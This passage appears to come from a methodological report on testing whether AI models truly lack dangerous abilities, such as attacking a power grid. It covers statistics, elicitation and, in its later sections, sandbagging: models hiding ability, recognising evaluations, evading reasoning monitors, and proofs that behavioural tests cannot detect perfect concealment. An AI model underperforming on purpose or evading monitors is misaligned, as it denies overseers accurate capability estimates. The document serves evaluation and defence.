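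Correlations across thousands of models cannot on their own show that one particular model lacks an ability, because a low score can come from either term of the formula, the ability or the error. For example, suppose a hacking suite has a loading of 0.8, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average model. A model that scores 0.5 below average might have a skill about 0.6 below average and no unusual error. But it could also be a good hacker that something prevented from showing its skill, with a skill 1.5 above average and an error of −1.7, since 0.8 × 1.5 − 1.7 = −0.5.

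More tasks would normally help distinguish a lack of ability from other causes of failure, because errors on separate tasks tend to cancel out. But if every task uses the same awkward tool, the model would do badly on all of them, and the statistical analysis would count this as a lack of ability. Scores on suites that share the tool would also correlate well with each other, which an incautious evaluator could take as a sign of convergent validity.

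A low factor score is also only a comparison with other models. It does not establish whether the model is below the level at which it becomes dangerous, and that level does not change when the average model improves. The population of models used for comparison is unstable. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the available models change quickly. A model trained specifically for security work may not follow the same pattern as the others.

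Correlations are still useful for catching bad results. If models that are good at programming are usually good at finding security flaws, and a new model programs very well but finds almost no flaws, evaluators should check for a broken tool or sandbagging before they accept the low score.

### Checking a suite of ten tasks

Suppose that a developer claims that its model, working alone, could not break into an electricity company's network and cut the power. It has a suite of ten tasks, and the model passes one of them. A reviewer who wants to know what the nine failures are worth can start by listing the components of the ability. In simplified form, an attacker has to find a usable flaw, turn it into a working attack, and then get from the first computer to the machines that control the power. The reviewer next assigns each task to a component:

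| Tasks | What the model has to do | Component | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Identify the flawed lines in a program's source code | Finding a flaw | 0 of 6 |
| 7–9 | Write an attack for a flaw that the task describes | Building an attack | 1 of 3 |
| 10 | Get from one computer to another in a practice network | Reaching the controls | 0 of 1 |

The map shows that six of the ten tasks follow one pattern, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. DeepMind's situational-awareness suite had a similar weakness, with nine of its eleven tasks built on the same idea. In the suite mapped here, only one task tests the component that might matter most.

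The reviewer then looks for other routes to the harm, preferably with the help of people who have defended such networks and did not design the suite. These defenders point out that an attacker could use a published flaw for which attack code is already available. That route avoids the skills tested in tasks 1 to 9, so eight of the nine failures concern steps that an attacker might be able to skip. The developer adds two tasks that require matching a piece of outdated software to a published flaw and using the existing code against a practice machine, and the model passes both.

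The next step is to test confounding skills separately. Tasks 1 to 6 require the model to submit its answer in a strict format, so the developer gives it the correct answers and asks it only to submit them. It succeeds on two of the six. When human graders accept answers in ordinary English, they find that the model identified the flaw in three of the six programs, so the original score of zero was due in large part to the format.

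The suite also needs tasks that the model should pass. For task 10, the developer writes an easy version in which the password for the second computer is in a plainly labelled file on the first. If the model failed this version too, the most likely explanation would be that its tools did not work or it had not understood the task. The model passes, so its failure on the original task probably reflects a lack of skill.

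A related check is to give the suite to people or systems known to have the ability. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes towards the church that researchers validated by comparing churchgoers with non-churchgoers. If their scores had not differed, that would have counted heavily against the scale. Similarly, if experienced security professionals do no better than data analysts on a hacking suite, the suite is measuring something else.

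For cyberattacks, evaluators can now make this comparison with AI systems as well. GPT-6.2 Astra has solved the AI Security Institute's hardest network simulation, so before claiming that a weaker model lacks the ability, OpenAI could run the suite on Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. If Astra failed, the weaker model's failure would be little evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators can't use an AI system for this comparison when no existing system is known to have the ability being tested.

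Of the model's nine failures in the example, only the failure on task 10 still supports the developer's claim after these checks. The model can find some flaws, and it can use published attacks without finding any, but both routes pass through the step that task 10 tests. The developer could drop most of the source-code tasks without loss and write a dozen new ones that require the model to move between computers, with varied networks, defences and tools.

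## Test two, the numbers: are the low scores reliably low?

After the checks on the ten-task suite, only the model's failure on task 10 still supported the developer's claim. If the model tried that task only once, the failure proves little, because a model with a 50% success rate would fail a single try half the time. To judge benchmark performance, a reviewer has to work out which success rates are compatible with the scores.

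### What zero successes rule out

Suppose the model fails all twenty attempts at task 10. The developer might report a success rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, because the usual formula gives zero whenever all the results are the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this does not prove the true probability of success is zero.

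A more useful calculation finds the success rate at which 20 failures in a row would be surprising. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent run, it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 13.9% for 20 runs and about 3% for 100. To bring it below 1%, a developer needs 299 runs without a success. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyses 60,000 runs by coding agents, recommends that evaluators calculate in advance how many runs they need.

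Other methods give slightly different bounds. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the formula above gives an upper bound of 25.9%, while the Wilson interval, used in the robotics paper *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), runs from 0 to 28%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, fails here because resampling zeros produces only zeros. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against using bootstrap intervals for them. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

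AISI gives models ten attempts at each of its simulated network attacks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all ten attempts only about 3% of the time, but a model with a rate of 10% would do so about 35% of the time. A model could therefore easily fail all ten attempts and still have an ability that an attacker could use by trying more times.

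### How many tries the attacker has

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 20 runs | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 63% |

A model that can do a task 1% of the time will usually fail every run of a 20-run test, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k.

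In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) set aside 1,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of 128 tries. When they gave the same model another 128 tries at each problem, it solved 19% of them. Some of these successes may be grading errors, because the same model graded the answers by comparing them with the correct ones. If it accepted one wrong answer in 600 at random, that alone would produce the 19%. But we would also expect this result from the formula, since 128 failures are compatible with success rates of up to 2.3%.

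Even a few repeated attempts can matter. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the model Qwen3.8-Max solved 838 tasks involving scientific software at least once in three attempts. It solved 383 of them exactly once, so a single attempt at any of those could easily have failed and suggested that the model couldn't do the task.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that when an attacker would have far more tries than the evaluators ran, the test data can give a lower bound on what the model can solve but not a reassuring upper bound. Even if some problems remain unsolved, the upper bound on pass@k is close to 100%. To show that a model has less than an even chance of success in 1,000 tries at one task, a developer would need about 4,300 runs without a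 success.

A reviewer therefore needs to know how many tries the actor named in the claim could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest simulation cost $168, and at that price the $1,000 budget in the power-grid example would cover five runs. If the model's success rate were 13.9%, the highest rate compatible with 20 failures, the attacker would have a 53% chance of at least one success in five runs.

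The actor must also be able to recognise a success. Someone who tests attack code on a private copy of a program sees at once whether it works, and can discard hundreds of failures. A novice who follows a model's laboratory instructions may wait weeks for a result and still not know whether a failure came from the instructions or their own technique. A failed first attempt against a live network might alert the defenders. Pass@1,000 may be the right measure for attack code tested privately, but success on the first try is closer to the real risk in a live attack.

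*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises pass@k as a measure for agents that operate computers, because users need the agent to succeed on the first attempt. It adds that, on a benchmark that never changes, a high pass@k may show only that an agent could find one successful sequence of actions and replay it. This is a good objection to using pass@k to measure a product's reliability, but an attacker may need only one sequence that works every time someone replays it.

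### Twenty failures on one task are not twenty separate facts

Suppose the model fails all ten tasks in a suite, 20 times each. If the 200 runs were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 1.5%. But if a task requires a technique the model does not know, repeated failures on it add little information after the first few.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. At 0, every run counts in full. At 1, each task always gives the same result, so 20 runs are worth only one. The design effect is the factor by which this overlap reduces the value of the runs:

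design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 runs give about as much information as 30 independent runs (200 / 6.7), and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 9.5%.

For example, the model might be able to solve only 26% of tasks of this kind, succeeding on each of those about 37% of the time. Its overall success rate would be about 9.5%, but about 5% of ten-task suites would contain only tasks it cannot solve. If success rates varied more smoothly between tasks (following a beta distribution, say), the same correlation would give a bound of about 5%, which is less cautious than the figure from the design effect.

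The 1.5% bound is valid for the model's average success rate on these ten tasks, which is the subject of the narrow claim. The 9.5% bound is valid for all tasks of the same kind, and the strong claim requires a bound that covers at least those tasks. Ye draws the same distinction and cites a study of repeated runs on coding tasks, in which the standard interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

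When every run fails, the developer cannot estimate the correlation from the data, because the results don't vary across tasks or runs. The developer has to use a value from similar tests where the model sometimes succeeds. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The model answered correctly 6.6% of the time, and the correlation was 0.304. By the formula, those 1,664 runs were equivalent to only about 83 independent ones, which is consistent with the wide interval the researchers report, 1.0% to 12.2%.

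A correlation of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for a model that does badly, but it is not a safe default. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations between about 0.5 and 0.77 for other models and tasks. At 0.7, the bound for the ten-task suite would be about 19%. A careful developer would report the bound for several correlations.

Repeating the same tasks brings diminishing returns. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that a language model's repeated ratings of an item are never worth more than 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between those ratings. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. If repeated runs of a task have a correlation of 0.3, ten tasks are worth at most 33 independent runs, so the bound stays above 8.5% however often the developer repeats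 them. Running 200 different tasks once each would lower it to 1.5%.

However, the new tasks must differ in substance. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* explains that tasks within one application share menus and navigation, so an agent's results on them are correlated. On realistic benchmark structures, confidence intervals calculated without accounting for this correlation excluded the true value more than half the time.

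### Small human baselines and arbitrary pass marks

The human scores that set a danger threshold are uncertain too. In the power-grid example, apprentices averaged 15 out of 40. Suppose only five apprentices took part, scoring 7, 11, 15, 18 and 24. The 95% confidence interval for the average apprentice would run from about 7 to 23. The model's score of 2 out of 40 is also only an estimate, and its Wilson interval extends up to about 6.6. The true gap could therefore be less than one exercise instead of 13. Both estimates are very unlikely to be that far off, but the developer cannot treat 15 as an exact threshold.

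DeepMind acknowledged that the human baselines in its scheming safety case were few and noisy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that DeepMind set the pass mark for its situational-awareness tests arbitrarily. Pass marks can hide a lot of ability. If a task counts as passed only when the model succeeds in at least half of its runs, a model that succeeds in 9 of 20 runs on every task scores zero. A reviewer should check how often the model succeeded on each task before looking at how many tasks it passed.

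Some developers instead report the hardest level of task the system completed. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that the reported level is a lower bound on the system's true level. The less sensitive the tests are near the true level, the further below it the reported level is likely to fall.

### Broken tasks, wrong grades and near misses

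All these calculations assume that every task is solvable and that the grader recognises a success. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an earlier examination of ten popular agent benchmarks, which found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. That error raises scores, so a false finding of inability is more likely to come from a task with a missing file or a grader that rejects correct answers.

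If four of the ten tasks in the suite were impossible, only 120 of the 200 failures would count as evidence that the system lacks the ability. With the assumed correlation of 0.3, the upper bound would rise from about 9.5% to about 15%. The simplest protection is to have a person or another system solve each task first. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows how to estimate the difficulty of individual tasks. Reviewers can use these estimates to find suspicious cases, such as a supposedly easy task that even strong models always fail.

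A grader that misses real successes weakens the evidence. If it detects only half of them, the 3% upper bound on the success rate after 100 independent failures becomes about 6%. The developer can estimate the grader's error rate by having people regrade a random sample, but a small sample can leave many errors undetected. If they recheck 50 of 200 failed runs and find no mistakes, the grader could still have missed as many as ten successes among the 200. With so few runs, people should check them all.

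High agreement between an AI grader and people does not remove the problem. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends estimating the grader's average error from a sample that people have graded, then correcting the overall result for it. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 did not even report agreement between graders corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the share across the field may differ.

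The developer must also decide what counts as a failure. In *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, evaluators record infrastructure faults separately and repeat the affected runs, but they count refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. These rules are sensible for measuring how useful an agent is. For an inability claim, however, evaluators should not count refusals as failures, and a model that ran out of budget might have succeeded with a larger one.

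*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes another kind of run that evaluators should separate out, in which the agent finishes without making a genuine attempt, for instance because it runs the wrong specialist model. The paper proposes setting a trivial score that requires almost no skill and recording whether each run beats it by a clear margin. Evaluators then analyse how well the agent did in the runs that passed that check.

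Near misses matter because an attacker may be able to finish what the model started. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, runs that failed the strict test still agreed with 75.4% of the diagnostic checks on average. Many of those checks may have been easy, so this does not mean the model did three quarters of the difficult work. The developer in the power-grid example should find out how many of the model's failed attempts a data analyst could repair within the three weeks the claim allows.

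### Estimating successes too rare to observe

When a success is too rare for ordinary testing, researchers can sometimes estimate its probability indirectly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which samples answers from a second model that produces the rare output more often, then adjusts for how much less likely the original model is to write them. Suppose 20 of 100 answers from the second model are successes, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those 20. The estimated success rate for the original model is then 20/100 × 1/10,000, or one in 50,000.

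The method depends on the second model succeeding in the same ways the original would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become extremely unstable or collapse if the second model rarely succeeds in some of those ways. A low estimate could then mean only that the second model favours a different method of attack.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each of many queries, the probability that the model responds with an unwanted behaviour, such as helping to make a dangerous chemical. The highest probability they observe grows predictably with the number of queries tested, so they can forecast how high it will be when users send far more. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

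These methods could strengthen a claim that a model almost never gives a particular dangerous answer. They are harder to apply to an attack with dozens of steps, because small differences between the two models at each step multiply into large ones over the whole run. For such tasks, developers still rely mostly on ordinary repeated runs.

### What a report has to disclose

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a card with each result, recording details such as the number of runs, the scoring rules and the confidence interval. A reviewer who wants to check a low score behind an inability claim needs somewhat more:

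- the number of runs and successes on each task, as well as the overall average
- the upper bound on the success rate, the method used to calculate it, and whether it applies to these tasks or to all tasks of their kind
- the assumed correlation between runs, where the value came from, and the bound if the correlation is higher
- any tools, techniques or environments that several tasks share
- how many tries the actor in the claim could afford, and how that actor would recognise a success
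- the number of people in the human baseline, with their individual scores and working conditions
- the pass mark, the reason for it, and when the developer chose it
- evidence that each task is solvable
- how often the grader misses real successes, and how many failed runs people rechecked
- separate counts of refusals, technical faults, exhausted budgets and runs without a genuine attempt
- how far the failed runs got, and whether the actor could have completed any of them

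## Test two, the effort: was the model's best performance found?

A bound calculated from repeated runs applies only to the set-up used in those runs. If the developer in the power-grid example runs 299 trials without a success, it can report a success rate below 1%, but only for the model with that prompt, those tools and that time limit, all of which an attacker can change.

Let s(m) be the model's success rate in set-up m. The ability that matters for the claim is the highest rate in any set-up the actor could arrange:

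ability = max s(m), over every set-up m available to the actor

Evaluators try only some of these set-ups, so their best score is a lower bound on the ability, sampling error aside. The score can only overstate what the actor could achieve if the evaluators use something the actor could not get, such as the freedom to retrain the model.

### What each method adds

The methods of elicitation, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, are better prompts, repeated attempts, tools and scaffolds, more computation, and further training, although the gains vary widely between tasks.

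Prompting a model takes little effort, but the results are hard to predict. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried sixteen system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a request) on several models, and also showed the models examples of solved tasks. Some prompts, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the task, but these sometimes raised scores too. Different models responded to different prompts. An evaluator who finds that one prompt doesn't raise a model's score has therefore learned little about whether another would.

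Repeated attempts can recover much more, as they did in the experiment by Labiad and colleagues, but only if the actor can recognise a success.

The clearest recent measurements of scaffolds come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

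OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this puzzled the company, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The scaffold was deleting the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, says that keeping the reasoning and compressing old messages instead of deleting them raised the score to 38.3%, while the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

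*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers built a scaffold in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The model's score rose from 13% to 95.35% without any change to its weights. Part of that gain came from another step, in which the researchers reran any game that scored below 80, using more computation, and kept the higher score.

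More computation usually means letting the model reason for longer before it acts. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. But with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning, the model scored 98.4% at medium effort, and higher settings added almost nothing. The extra computation may have helped mainly because the weaker scaffold made the model repeat work.

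Further training is the most intrusive method because it changes the model itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two earlier studies of models that researchers had deliberately made to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored the missing ability. Hofstätter and colleagues could restore it by prompting when the test was multiple-choice, but one model recovered its ability on a programming task only through training.

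| Method | Model and test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A model made to underperform, on hacking exercises | 8 |
| Training on one solved example | The same model and exercises | about 35 |
| Keeping reasoning and compressing old messages | GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 25 |
| Program-writing scaffold, with some reruns | GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 82 |
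| Medium to maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | 24 |
| Scaffold that preserves reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 36 |

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with an adapted scaffold (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

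The standard score is useful for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions, but an inability claim should rest on the higher score. OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by enabling two settings in its own programming interface, so this kind of adaptation does not require specialized laboratory techniques. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 80% and tested GPT-6.2 Astra only on the standard scaffold, it would have wrongly declared the model safely below the threshold.

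Better elicitation can also be cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best result with the adapted scaffold cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best result with the standard one. A developer therefore can't assume that an attacker with little money would be limited to the standard scaffold's lower score.

The score penalises wasted actions, so some of the gap between 70.3% and 100% may come from levels that the model finished inefficiently rather than levels it left unsolved. If an attacker cares only about finishing, this is another reason the standard score understates the model's ability.

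### When to stop looking

No evaluator can try every set-up, so a developer needs a rule for when to stop, and should choose it before seeing the results. A sensible rule is to continue until further effort stops improving the model's performance.

A plateau with one method can be well below a model's best performance, so gains need to level off across different methods. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra gained 16.2 points when ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to high, 4.5 from the next increase and 3.4 from the last. An evaluator who adjusted nothing else might have concluded that the model's limit was not far above 63%, but changing the scaffold added another 36 points.

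In the power-grid example, the developer could write 20 extra exercises for development and keep the 40 test exercises out of use. Suppose the model first solves 1 of the 20. Better prompts raise this to 2, a new scaffold to 5, and a longer time limit to 6. Training on demonstrations adds nothing, and neither does a scaffold by a different team. The developer had decided to stop after two different methods in a row failed to help, so it now freezes the best set-up and runs the test exercises. The model solves 11 of 40, where it had solved 2 before. That is still below the apprentices' average of 15, but the gap has shrunk from 13 exercises to 4. (On so few development exercises a gain of one could be luck, so each round needs repeated runs.)

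Separate development tasks matter because a developer who watches the test score can stop improving the set-up while the score is comfortably low. They also keep the evaluators from training the model on the test answers. Such training would err on the side of caution for an inability claim, but it would make the final score hard to interpret.

Before stopping, evaluators should read the records of failed runs. A failure is spurious if it comes from something the actor could easily fix, such as a tool that timed out, a task that the model abandoned early, or a scaffold that deleted what the model had learned. If 5 of the 14 failures on the development exercises are spurious, a score that has stopped rising shows only that nobody has fixed these problems. The evaluators should repair the set-up and start another round.

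The effort also has to match the actor in the claim. Goemans and colleagues tie their evaluation set-ups to the threat actor and expect the safety case to include evidence that the testing followed best practice. A data analyst with $1,000 could not have designed the program-writing scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, but he could use a published one. Evaluators should therefore give the model the best scaffold the actor could obtain. If the claim covers people who can download the weights, the evaluators also have to train the model. A claim about a system pursuing its own goals is not limited by what an outside actor could obtain, so the evaluators have to get as close to the model's best performance as they can. Even a search that meets this standard covers only the methods available at the time, so improvements made after release need a separate allowance.

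### What published studies leave out

Readers often cannot tell from a published evaluation how hard the researchers tried to find the model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. A language model extracted the details from every abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers where this was readable.

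Where a paper tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether the mode was on. Where the model could use tools, only 5.6% of full texts reported on tool use. Researchers reported on prompting far more often (71.9%), although it is one of the weakest methods of elicitation. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied.

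The models were often old as well. Gringras and Salahshoor used an index of general capability to measure how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It is therefore much clearer that the models lagged than by how much. Despite the lag, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

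Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with discouraging results had tested the most outdated models, and did not find this pattern.

They also illustrate how weak set-ups might compound, with an example in which nine successive downgrades reduce a score on a software engineering benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. The drop is a poor measure of elicitation because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to an older model. The disclosure figures are more useful to a reviewer. Researchers who did not mention tools may still have supplied them, but a developer who cites such a paper as evidence of inability cannot take credit for unrecorded effort.

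### Models that may not be trying

A search for the best set-up can fail if the model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues describe several ways sandbagging could arise. A future model might do it to serve a goal of its own, or a malicious developer might train it to. It could also happen by accident, for example if training meant to remove a dangerous ability only suppresses it, leaving it available in other circumstances.

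To sandbag only on tests, a model has to recognise them. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes increased signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

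Developers can no longer answer the worry about sandbagging by saying that the model does not know it is being tested, so they need evidence that it is trying. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily fail it deliberately, and may even try harder, as students usually do when they know an exam has begun.

### An experiment in catching sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators can find such evidence. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tasks unless the red team unlocked them, so the researchers could measure how much ability was missing. The other three were not sandbagging. The red team gave two of these harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages mid-answer, and padded the third to make it look like a larger model. A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

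In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It thought each of the honest models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit for release was sandbagging. Automated transcript readers made its judgments worse. One flagged an honest model partly because its accuracy, 49.9%, was so close to 50% that it looked deliberate.

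In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. For each task, it trained the model under test many times on a single correct solution from a stronger model, and kept the version that improved most. This exposed one of the sandbaggers, and the team finished with two of five classifications correct. It ran out of time before training the other sandbagger on the hacking exercises where that model underperformed. When the researchers did this afterwards, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

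The same model gained only 13 points when the red team unlocked it, so the training did more than restore the hidden performance. Models that were not sandbagging improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, training brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. A large gain after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging.

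An inability claim does not depend on proving whether the model was sandbagging. If the model remains well below the danger threshold after training that would have removed any sandbagging, it matters little whether it had been sandbagging before. If training raises the model above the threshold, the claim fails for any actor who could train it in the same way, even if the model had not been sandbagging. Claims about customers who cannot train the model are harder to judge, because the developer has to decide whether the training uncovered an ability that those customers might reach by other means or taught the model something new.

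The demonstration has to come from the task in question. Training on other tasks helped with the model that underperformed broadly but not with the one that underperformed selectively, and training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the lost performance. This restriction is serious because a developer of a leading model may have neither a stronger model to provide solutions nor any human examples of the dangerous task. The evidence is also narrow, since both sandbaggers in the main game came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own may be harder to restore than one that researchers have locked.

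### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Mahran's October 2026 paper gives a mathematical reason why the blue team's task was hard. A person with normal colour vision can deliberately fail a colour test by answering as if red and green looked the same. A colour-blind person cannot fake a pass, provided that the examiner can tell red from green and shows both, so passing proves that a person can see the difference. Failing proves that a person cannot see it only if they were trying to pass.

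Mahran describes a model in two steps. A perception map P turns each input s into what the model perceives, and an emission map E turns that into a reply:

reply = E(P(s))

If the model cannot tell two inputs apart, then P(s₁) = P(s₂) and it must reply to both in the same way, so it will get at least one wrong when no single reply is right for both. But a model that can tell them apart can still use an E that ignores the difference. Mahran proves that a model that draws all the distinctions a weaker model does can reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly, in which case no behavioural test can tell the two models apart.

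Behavioural tests can therefore show that an ability is absent only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever its perception allows it to. A safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume this cooperation, even if the developer does not state the assumption.

The proof assumes that replies depend only on what the model perceives in the current input, so the model carries no memory from one question to the next. The concealment must also be exact, so the model must be able to predict how the weaker model would answer. Mahran proves only that a suitable set of replies exists, not that any real model could compute them. Imperfect concealment can leave traces, but these show only that the model differs from what the evaluator expected, not that it is hiding something.

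The theory also concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. Mahran acknowledges that a program that copies its input back tells all inputs apart but has no skill. So the result does not provide a way to measure hacking ability or an estimate of how likely a current model is to sandbag.

Better prompts and scaffolds cannot reveal an ability that a model continues to conceal perfectly. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a capable model would conceal the ability perfectly, and a 5% chance that a capable, cooperative model would fail because of poor elicitation. The chance that a capable model fails is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. Better elicitation can reduce the 5%, but the total cannot fall below 20% as long as the concealment holds.

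### What training and model internals add

The theorem does not cover training, because training produces a different model, which may no longer conceal anything. If training would uncover 90% of the concealment, the reviewer's 20% estimate for it falls to 2%, and the chance that a capable model still fails falls from 24% to about 7%. The 90% is invented, and the auditing game is far too small to provide a real figure, but training that uncovers concealment clearly lowers that chance.

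Adding random noise to a model's weights works on a similar principle. An honest model usually gets worse, while a sandbagging model may improve if the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. Mahran recounts a study by Tice and colleagues, who found significant improvements in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark when they had told the model to underperform. A smaller trial used Mistral Large, which had no instruction or training to do badly but had found a note that gave it a reason to. Noise raised its score on 30 arithmetic problems from 66.6% to 100%. The method needs no demonstrations, which makes it attractive for dangerous tasks. However, Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, where noise can destroy the ability as well.

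Evaluators can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, which is a simple classifier. In the auditing game, probes for patterns associated with dishonesty gave consistently high readings for the sandbagger that underperformed broadly, which the blue team had missed using transcripts and prompts. The probes did not work on the other sandbagger. They also reacted to double negatives, which one of the honest models overused, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the correct signal.

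A probe's failure to find a distinction is weak evidence that the model doesn't make it. Mahran shows that a probe can reveal that a model distinguishes two things, but can rule this out only if the probe loses none of the information it reads. Probes can therefore refute a claim of inability more easily than they can support one.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but the model has more control over what it writes. Mahran cites experiments in which Li and colleagues told models to underperform and had a monitor check their reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2–6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models did not know they were being monitored, and 16–36% when they did. Because models are now better at recognising evaluations, it is safer to assume the higher range.

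For the power-grid claim, the developer should report the model's scores with and without training on demonstrations. If it has no suitable demonstrations, it can run the noise test, but it should also list the model's cooperation as an assumption in the safety case and justify that assumption.

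## Test three: does failure carry over to the deployed system?

Suppose the developer in the power-grid example has good exercises, enough runs and a thorough search for the model's best performance, and the model still falls well short of the apprentices. The developer does not yet know whether this failure will transfer, that is, whether the model will also fall short when a customer connects it to a company's records, lets it work for a week and steps in whenever it gets stuck.

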